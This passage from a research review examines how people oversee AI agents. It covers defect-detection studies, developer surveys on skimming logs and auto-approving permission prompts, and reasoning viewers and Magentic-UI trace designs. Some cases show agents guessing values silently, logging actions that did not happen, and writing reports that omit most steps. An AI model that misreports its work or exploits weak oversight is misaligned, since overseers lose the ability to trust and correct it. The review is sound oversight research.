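People's eyes paused less often on resolved tasks than on unresolved ones (147 against 167 times per minute), but this seems to have come largely from differences between people. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and not the other, their eyes paused about seven more times per minute on the resolved task. The watch's measures mostly reflected people settling down as the session went on, and didn't distinguish good outcomes from bad, or even faulty code from correct code. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

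Averages over a whole task may also hide the brief moment when someone notices a problem. A person can also look at `<=` without asking what happens when two times are equal. Time spent not typing, a simpler measure, did better. It made up 62% of participants' time on the tasks they resolved and 43% on the others. They may have been reading or thinking, though the logs aren't enough to confirm it. A company that judged oversight by how much people clicked and typed could well reward the wrong people.

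### What developers do at work

Short exercises with planted defects can't show how developers check agents on their own projects, but recent interviews and surveys suggest that the shortcuts seen in the laboratory are common there too. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. The Magentic-UI studies look at silent defects in web tasks.

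Few developers follow an agent's steps from start to finish. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers working on tasks from their own projects. The developers alternated between monitoring the agent and waiting. While waiting, some supervised another agent, and one said they might watch YouTube. Another described reading for a bit, leaving, and stopping the agent if something seemed badly off when they returned. That may catch an agent that has gone far off course, but not a defect that shows no obvious sign.

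The 17 developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) monitored agents even less. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it skimmed. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and review afterwards. In review they relied on rules of thumb, assuming that the code was correct if the tests passed and that the agent had probably followed the plan if the plan was good. They spot-checked summaries and changed files, and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to catch mistakes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, mostly with staff of one company, and participants usually gave agents small jobs. Skipping the intermediate steps leaves much more unchecked in longer runs.

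*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found more self-reported interest in the record. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Two-thirds of respondents said they checked reasoning, logs or trajectories to understand what an agent had done. But of the 107 who answered the later questions, 42% said they sometimes cut these checks short or skipped them because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely turned a user into a maintainer of the AI. Another found that the reasoning disappeared once the final answer appeared.

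*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, suggests that more systematic checking is rare. Of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. This is compatible with the two-thirds in the other survey, since glancing at a log on the screen takes much less work than keeping and auditing one.

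In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, fewer than half of developers said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. These requests should be easier to check than other agent work, because the agent stops and shows the developer one action at a time. Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

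Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports behaviour rather than self-reports. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Lower stakes do not explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline fits what people told Salerno and colleagues, that they no longer read familiar requests.

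A viewer could also show actions by the agent that code review can't. A developer could in principle have found every defect in *Looks Fine to Me* by reading the finished function. But if an agent reads a password file or deletes data along the way, the finished code may contain no sign of it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record or audit log of what the agent had done, although many already struggled to keep up with the reasoning on their screens.

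## Interactive displays of a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning is the simplest part of a trajectory to test, because a maths problem and its worked solution fit on one screen and involve no tools or files. Researchers have rearranged such solutions in several ways and measured whether people then catch more mistakes.

### One problem in four formats

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), compared plain text with three interactive formats. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. If a solution mistakenly divided the length by 10 instead of 12, it would give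 a length of 12 feet and an area of 60 square feet. In plain text, this mistake would be in the middle of a paragraph, and the reader would have to keep track of the numbers while looking for it.

Interactive chain of thought (iCoT) keeps the model's reasoning in sentences but splits the screen in two. The left side shows the problem and a short summary of its quantities, and the right side shows the solution one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. Each quantity has its own colour on both sides, so a reader can match the 20 in a calculation to the 20 in the problem.

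Interactive program of thought (iPoT) turns the solution into something like computer code, with a panel that tracks the value of each variable. The faulty bathroom solution might look like this:

```
tile   = 6                  # inches
width  = 10 * tile / 12     # 5 feet
length = 20 * tile / 10     # 12 feet
area   = width * length     # 60 square feet
```

Readers can more easily question the 10 at the end of the third line when a 12 is directly above it. iPoT also has playback buttons, but unlike the other two formats, it doesn't show one step at a time.

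In iGraph, each quantity is a node and each operation is an arrow that runs from left to right. The tile size and the 20 tiles lead to 120 inches, then to 12 feet, then to the area, so a reader who doubts the area can follow the arrows back to the conversion. This graph is much simpler than a graph of an agent's actions, such as the view of coding runs in *From Watching to Steering* (2026).

### Detection and time

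Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and randomly assigned each to one of four formats. They excluded four people whose times were implausibly short or long, leaving 125. Each participant judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and identified the faulty step in any they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten solutions had a planted mistake, each of a different type, such as a wrong operator, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. The mistakes came from an existing dataset with labelled errors, and a language model converted the same content into all four formats.

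| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants gave more accurate verdicts with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047 for iCoT, 0.023 for iPoT and 0.003 for iGraph). Accuracy did not differ reliably among the interactive formats. Participants were not significantly faster with any of them than with plain text, and the differences of five to seven seconds were small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 40 seconds.

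The paper reports the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, naming the step and time in its overall test of whether the four groups differed. Three different measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons with plain text do vary between measures, and they are the evidence for better accuracy.

A more serious problem is that nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were wrong. Zhou and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts an error detection rate, but someone who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than the iGraph average. A format that only made people more suspicious would therefore score higher. With one correct solution per participant, the study also has little data on false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover nine types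 of mistake without tiring participants.

Naming the faulty step is better evidence, because a participant who suspects every solution still has to choose among four to seven steps. Participants using iGraph scored 19 points higher on this measure than those reading plain text (p < 0.001). So the interactive formats probably helped people find mistakes in short solutions. No single type of mistake showed a significant difference, but each participant saw only one example of each, so the study can't show whether the formats help more with some types than others.

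### What people thought of the step-by-step reveal

Participants who used an interactive format also rated how much they agreed that showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer. Ratings were neutral or positive for 97% of iGraph users, 82% of iCoT users and 57% of iPoT users.

These ratings don't show that gradual reveal helped anyone find a mistake. They count people who neither agreed nor disagreed as favourable, and the statement they rated was about clarity. The reveal was also combined with the split screen, the summary and the colours, and no group used a version with just one of these features removed. iPoT users didn't have the reveal and did about as well as iCoT users, which is, if anything, evidence against it. A direct test would show some participants a graph step by step and others the same graph all at once.

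iCoT's step-by-step reveal also differs from the gradual disclosure that long trajectories need. Its users click through every step in order, so a summary can't hide a faulty step.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of organising reasoning, all as static text. Fifty students judged six versions of the same short problem, some with a planted mistake. Their preferences were a poor guide to how well they detected mistakes. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. Its users named the faulty step 57.1% of the time, against 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step text, and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct versions, against 7.7%. The format most often chosen as best for locating mistakes split the problem into smaller questions. Its users named the faulty step 90.5% of the time but had the highest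 false-alarm rate, 20.8%.

The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to only two and five false alarms in 26 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap in naming the faulty step is less likely to be chance. Participants also saw the same problem solved six times, so they may have known the solution well by the end.

Plain text did worse than the alternative in Zhou and colleagues' study, which kept the content and changed the display. It did better in Lim and colleagues' study, which changed the reasoning itself. One plausible explanation is that colours and arrows make each calculation easier to trace, whereas a plan adds more text to check.

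### Long reasoning and ReTrace

The solutions in these studies have only a few steps. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, write far more. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. The paper's viewer, ReTrace, displays the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, one of the few reasoning models that show their reasoning in full.

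A second model sorts R1's text into four phases and summarizes each one: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. In this full form of gradual disclosure, the user starts with the summaries and clicks through to smaller phases and then the original sentences. One view arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another puts them on a timeline. Felder and colleagues tried a third view, made of nodes and arrows, with four experts but dropped it because its links crossed, leaving it with no advantage on dense reasoning.

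Eighteen people then used the two remaining views and the raw text, with a different problem for each. They summarised the model's strategy, picked the step at which it became confident, estimated how much of the reasoning consisted of checking, looked for redundant steps and judged whether the answer was right.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
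| Error in estimated share of checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Picked the right point of confidence | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The better summaries suggest that people understood the strategy better, and the researchers who scored the summaries didn't know which display each person had used. The near-perfect estimates are weaker evidence of understanding, because people could read each phase's share off the screen in both views. The blocks significantly reduced workload (p = 0.014), but neither view significantly changed the time people took. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the views to raw text.

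None of this shows that ReTrace helps people catch wrong answers. The problems were easy, such as adding up the hair clips someone sold in two months. Nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with raw text, so there was almost no room for improvement.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a viewer aimed more directly at mistakes. It marks suspicious steps in red and draws links to later steps that depend on them. In a test on 13 long pieces of reasoning, its automatic checker caught about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. Sixteen participants rated the viewer 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group and didn't score the faults participants found, so the ratings don't support the paper's claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text. Some participants complained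 that the links became too cluttered to follow when one step affected many others.

### Effort and persuasion

R1's raw reasoning is tiring to read. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati showed 100 people five questions about dates and events, each with an answer and reasoning. Each group of 25 saw one kind of reasoning. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the mental demand at 4.65 for raw R1 reasoning, 2.87 for summaries of it and 2.31 for short reasoning that a program had built from the relevant facts and verified as correct.

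For mental demand, raw reasoning differed significantly only from verified reasoning. Its difference from summaries fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), which is odd for ratings so far apart, but raw reasoning did score significantly worse than summaries on effort and frustration. The paper calls these ratings medians, which can't be right, because the median of 25 whole-number ratings is a whole number. The broad pattern is believable, but the exact figures may be unreliable. Participants only rated the reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the easier versions helped them find mistakes.

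Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for most participants to solve. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With R1's full reasoning, participants accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. The reasoning seems to have made people more willing to accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

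Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. This conclusion is too strong for R1's reasoning, which didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers. It better fits the one-sided explanations another model wrote in favour of each answer, which raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58%. Arguments on both sides lowered it to 46.9%, but each group had only about 100 judgements, so differences this small could be chance.

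Participants' ratings of the reasoning were again a poor indicator of how accurately they judged the answers. They accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they rated its reasoning as helpful and 35.6% of the time when they rated it as unhelpful. Their verdicts were correct less often when they found the reasoning helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%).

### From word problems to agent runs

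Undergraduates can solve the bathroom problem themselves, and the question contains every fact they need. A person checking an agent often has neither advantage. In the invented orders run, the reasoning is consistent throughout, but the agent picks the wrong region because a file tool loaded only part of the data. An iGraph built from the written reasoning alone would show no errors.

In one case in *When the Chain Breaks*, R1 had to find a 1977 baseball statistic and gave a figure with hedges such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps used the same figure without hedging, though R1 had gathered no new evidence. A participant with little knowledge of the subject traced this change with the ReasonDiag viewer, but the viewer had already used a web search to mark the factual error. Without an outside source, a reader could have noticed that the doubt disappeared but could not have told whether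 the figure was wrong.

Linking each value to its origin seems the design idea most likely to carry over to agent trajectories. A graph of the orders run that linked the $84 average to the tool result and its row count would put the decisive evidence where a reader might look. Felder and colleagues expect agents with tools to need richer displays that include data flow and abandoned paths. A plausible process can still mislead readers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people accepted a web agent's wrong results because the steps looked reasonable.

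### When the reasoning doesn't show what produced the answer

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. It isn't always faithful, and readers are poor at working out which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this by deleting one earlier sentence at a time and having the model write the next sentence again:

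$$c \text{ influences the next sentence} \iff M(q,\, r \setminus c) \not\equiv M(q,\, r)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning so far, and $M$ gives the model's next sentence. An earlier sentence $c$ counts as influential if deleting it, which leaves $r \setminus c$, changes the meaning of the next sentence.

Eighty people each answered 50 questions about a model's reasoning on simple maths problems, choosing the one influential sentence from four. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres, and the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting the earlier sentence that repeats this distance from the problem made no difference, although that sentence is a natural choice.

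The test is narrow. The model still had the original problem, so it could get the 60 metres from there, and a change in the next sentence might not change the final answer. The result shows that people misread how the text affects the model, but it doesn't show whether they can spot bad arithmetic.

The faithfulness of written reasoning matters much more for explaining an agent's behaviour, such as why it skipped a test or opened a password file, than for checking a calculation. A complete and correct calculation proves that the bathroom is 50 square feet, even if the model reached the number some other way. An explanation of behaviour, however, may give an innocent reason when there was another cause, or leave out something that influenced the choice. Many commercial products also show a summary instead of the full reasoning. For an agent with tools, the record of its tool calls and their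 results is safer evidence.

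## Magentic-UI: three studies of people checking a web agent

Magentic-UI is a web agent from Microsoft Research designed to keep its user involved. It can operate a browser, run code and handle files. The user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. Besides written reasoning, its trace lists the task, the planned steps, each action and a summary of each group of actions on one side of the screen. The other side shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a written summary and a final answer.

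In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people check Magentic-UI's work. They first observed people using the ordinary trace, then tried three ways of summarising it, and finally compared a redesigned viewer with the original. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

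### The price of an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check an agent while multitasking. Participants asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart and to save all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site in a file. The third task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits in a year.

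Of the attempts that reached an answer, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong. The most common fault in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six cases. Only three of the six participants affected noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the older child, and the younger child gets in free. Four visits cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440, so if the annual passes cost $300 in total, the family saves $140. If the agent guesses $20 for the older child's ticket, it calculates $400 for four visits and a saving of $100. This is a silent defect, much like the one in the invented orders run, because the arithmetic is correct and the answer is plausible.

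The price also depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed that they didn't. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The researchers scored leniently, accepting default choices like these unless a participant had asked for something else. Some participants were lenient too, including one who noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

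In the one failed pizza order, the trace was wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log when it listed three items as added. The cart, visible in the browser on the other side of the same screen, contained only two.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. A plausible figure for the saving would not prompt them to look further. One participant noticed that the agent was taking the aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

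People who rely on the agent's closing summary miss most of the run. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent's final report referred to only about one in eleven of its actions. A good summary should leave out most actions, but the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so readers couldn't tell from the amount of detail in a report that something had gone wrong.

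The ten wrong aquarium answers reflect what the person and the agent achieved together, not how often people detected defects, because someone could spot the guessed price without managing to get a better answer. Participants were also handling three tasks at once, and nobody used a different viewer for comparison. The study shows that people with the ordinary trace let serious defects through, but not how much the trace contributed.

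### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Flowchart shows the run as boxes and arrows, which for the aquarium question would lead from finding the pass and ticket prices to calculating the saving. Citation is a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.

Specification puts the outcome first and consists of two lists. Requirements are conditions the answer must meet, which someone could write before the run starts. For example, the calculation might have to cover all four family members. Assumptions are choices the agent made that affect the answer, such as treating the family as non-residents. Clicking an item in either list opens screenshots with the evidence highlighted.

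In this Wizard-of-Oz study, the researchers wrote the summaries by hand, doing the work of software that didn't exist yet. Participants checked finished runs on questions from AssistantBench, a collection of time-consuming web tasks with known answers. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. For each design, they saw two wrong outputs and one right one, and said whether each was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. The original trace was always available beside the summary.

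| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong outputs | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right outputs | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Mean seconds on wrong outputs | 427 | 294 | 542 |
| Mean seconds on right outputs | 320 | 574 | 492 |
| Mean preference rank (1 = best of four) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The percentages for wrong outputs fit 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Specification did best, but each design was paired with different questions, and some wrong answers were easier to doubt than others. One of Specification's wrong outputs was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7am, which many people would suspect immediately. One of Flowchart's was a link to dog genome files, which few people could judge by looking at it.

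The scoring also differed between designs. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on some questions, and before the analysis they decided where to count it as right. They accepted it for both of Citation's wrong outputs but for only one of the two wrong outputs in each of the other designs. The study is useful for generating ideas, but differences between the questions could easily explain the ranking.

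Participants also took longest overall with Specification, and they went back to the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Some found its lists hard to connect with what the agent had done. That difficulty may have helped by making people look at the evidence more closely, in which case part of Specification's higher score would come from the extra effort.

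With all of the designs, checking the agent's answer took about as long as participants expected to spend doing the task themselves, so the agent may have saved them little work. Before each task, they estimated that doing it themselves would take between 7 and 8 minutes on average. Checking took about 6.5 minutes with Flowchart or Citation and almost 9 with Specification. The comparison is rough because the checking times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, and the estimates were capped at "10+" minutes.

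Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last of the four displays for overall preference (3.00). But it came first (2.00) among the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process hides a bad step

Six participants accepted a wrong answer at least partly because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Often it was, but an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. A flowchart of the aquarium run would show the right steps in the right order, but not that the agent guessed the youth price when it was supposed to find ticket prices. Someone who asks only whether they would have done the task the same way has no reason to check that step.

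The same question does work when a step is missing. One wrong output listed Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had supposedly recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and a flowchart makes that omission fairly easy to see.

Four participants said they accepted a wrong answer because it came with evidence. A screenshot can confirm that a price appears on a page, but the page may be out of date or apply to the wrong visitors, and the screenshot doesn't show better sources that the agent never opened. One participant said citations force people to follow the agent's path. Five participants skipped some screenshots when several supported the same point, even though the researchers had selected the screenshots by hand.

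Participants used the process to find mistakes as well as to excuse them, so hiding it wasn't a good solution either. They wanted an overview from which they could reach the details, as the layered summaries in DiLLS provide for runs with several agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore kept the two lists from Specification and linked them directly to the full trace.

### A checklist inside the trace

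The third study compared this new viewer with a close copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. The copy kept all the agent's text and screenshots, added a magnifying tool, and left out the chat and live browser. The new viewer had the same trace with requirements and assumptions underneath, plus a brief summary, highlighted evidence and links to the original websites. Clicking a requirement, assumption or highlight scrolled the other parts of the screen to the matching evidence.

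Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based these marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met it. In the aquarium run, a youth price that the agent admitted guessing might get a question mark, but one that it wrongly reported finding would get a tick. The agent's choice to treat the family as non-residents would appear under assumptions.

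Twelve new participants each checked eight finished runs, four with each viewer. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the viewers and which questions went with each. Participants had about five minutes per question, could use the web freely, and gave a yes or no verdict followed by a confidence rating from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New viewer | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
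|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Mean seconds, all outputs | 232.9 | 221.3 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Mean seconds, wrong outputs caught | 270.8 | 229.6 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Mean confidence, all outputs | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Mean confidence, wrong outputs caught | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Mean confidence, wrong outputs accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
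| Mean confidence, right outputs accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The paper emphasises that people found errors faster with the new viewer. They took about 41 seconds less on the wrong outputs they caught, but the interval for this difference includes zero. The comparison also leaves out the errors people missed, so the averages with and without the new viewer may come from different people and different questions. Across all outputs, people took about 12 seconds less with the new viewer.

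### How many wrong outputs people caught

The paper gives no separate detection rates for wrong outputs, but its averages are enough to reconstruct them. Confidence ratings are whole numbers, so each average must be a whole-number total divided by the number of ratings. With the ordinary trace, the average of 3.54 for wrong outputs caught fits 46 divided by 13, and the 3.64 for those accepted fits 40 divided by 11. For right outputs, the average was 1.50 when people rejected them, which fits 3 divided by 2, and 5.05 when they accepted them, which fits 111 divided by 22. Together, these reproduce the overall average in the paper:

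$$\frac{46 + 40 + 3 + 111}{13 + 11 + 2 + 22} = \frac{200}{48} \approx 4.17$$

The same method gives 221/48, or 4.60, for the new viewer. The counts also reproduce the overall accuracy and average times for both viewers.

| Reconstructed count | Ordinary trace | New viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
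| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

If the reconstruction is right, the detection rate was 54% with both viewers, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The people who raised those false alarms rated their confidence at 1 and 2 out of 7, so they were close to guessing. The study provides no evidence that the new viewer helped people find more defects, but the sample is too small to show that the viewers are equally good. A rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent suggests that the true difference in detection could be as large as about 28 percentage points in either direction.

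The confidence ratings are more worrying because people who accepted an output with the new viewer were about equally confident whether it was right or wrong (4.71 and 4.82). With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident in the outputs they accepted when those were right. They could have found more of the errors they had missed by rechecking the answers they felt least sure about, which would have been little help with the new viewer.

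The rise in confidence could be chance, because there were only 11 missed errors with each viewer, the interval barely excludes zero, and the paper makes several comparisons. But ACTER's explanations of simulated car crashes also raised confidence without improving performance.

### Ticks, browsers and hand-made notes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. This is plausible because a tick looks like the result of a check even when it only repeats the agent's claim. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain. But the viewer also added highlights, links, explanations and assumptions, any of which could have reassured people. Testing a version with the same lists but no ticks would help separate the causes.

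The researchers also point out that participants could use the browser, and many simply did the task themselves. This could have reduced the difference in accuracy between the viewers, since people who find the answer themselves have less need of a trace. It doesn't explain as well why people became more confident in wrong answers. Several participants also said they wouldn't put this much effort into everyday checking, so detection at work could be lower than 54%.

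The hand-made annotations could have affected the results in either direction. People probably chose relevant evidence more reliably than software would, so a working product might perform worse. But the annotations copied the agent's mistakes by design. A system that checked each requirement independently could mark some of those mistakes with a red cross instead of a tick, though it would also make its own mistakes.

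How people divided their attention may matter as much as any of these features. Nine participants checked things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and several compared the agent's text with its screenshots, but they often missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, someone working this way would confirm the multiplication without checking the guessed price.

Omissions were also hard to check for. One question asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long on a certain streaming service. The agent answered that no film fitted, but the correct answer was *Nosferatu the Vampyre*. Evidence from the agent's search may not reveal a film that the search missed. Every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one question, but the viewer gave them no good way to find out what it hadn't explored.

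The list of assumptions may have a benefit that the accuracy score doesn't measure. One participant said that with the ordinary trace they had to read a lot to find out what the agent had assumed, while the new viewer showed it clearly. The agent's assumptions could be inconsistent even between similar tasks. It assumed that a family lived in Washington for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but assumed that they didn't for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. A family could use the list to catch a wrong assumption about where they live, although a benchmark with a single correct answer might not count it as a defect. Participants also wanted to change the assumptions they disagreed with, which the viewer did not allow.

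### Live pages with the evidence highlighted

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a later study of web agents, produced a similar pattern with automatic annotations. Its viewer uses a language model to pick out the pages that the agent's answer depended on. It then opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the evidence highlighted in red. If the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

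HANSEL is designed to remove clutter. The researchers read 96 web-agent runs and found that only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in an average run were needed to check the answer. HANSEL reduced the number of pages from 5.2 to 2.4 per run, but it left out 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary chat display with links to sources. Both gave access to the agent's full list of steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent's answer was wrong, they had to notice the error and fix it.

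| | Chat display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean seconds on correctly answered tasks | 168 | 130 |
| Mean confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Correct answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |

HANSEL's time saving is much better established than the one in the Magentic-UI study. It was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and nearly the same when the researchers included tasks that people got wrong. Confidence also rose significantly. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.29). For cases where the agent was wrong, the percentages correspond to 19 successes out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 without it.

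Screen recordings help explain the time saving. When people reached the right answer with the chat display, they usually retraced the agent's steps in a separate browser. They stayed within the interface in only 2 of 42 such cases, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. However, Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct. Similar reasoning misled people in the Magentic-UI studies. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because a researcher was present and had asked them for correct answers.

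### Watching an agent as it works

All these comparisons used finished runs, which people could read at their own pace. People watching a run in progress also have to keep up with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with dark patterns, deceptive designs such as a ticked box that signs people up for data sharing. They built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

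The supervised runs were recordings. The agent's written plan appeared on one side and its browser actions on the other, much as in Magentic-UI. Participants could pause, let the agent continue, or, if they disagreed with it, skip the rest of the task.

People generally did better when supervising the agent. 80% avoided the ticked-box dark pattern when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. The paper reports improvement on 14 of the 16 patterns, but its figures show 10 improvements, four cases in which everyone succeeded both ways, and two declines. Some of the improvement was due to Operator itself, which was the most robust of the six agents the researchers had tested. People also often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, which could protect them even if they didn't recognise the deception.

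But their attention narrowed. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four said they looked only at the product the agent had selected, and another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. A checker who sees only the agent's choice can't easily judge whether it was a good one, and a viewer that shows only the evidence an agent used could cause the same problem.

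Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. A person reading a finished run can go back to an action they missed. Thirteen participants said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made a choice. The study didn't compare the split screen with another layout, so we can't tell whether the layout caused the drop in awareness. Watching someone else act might have a similar effect with any display.

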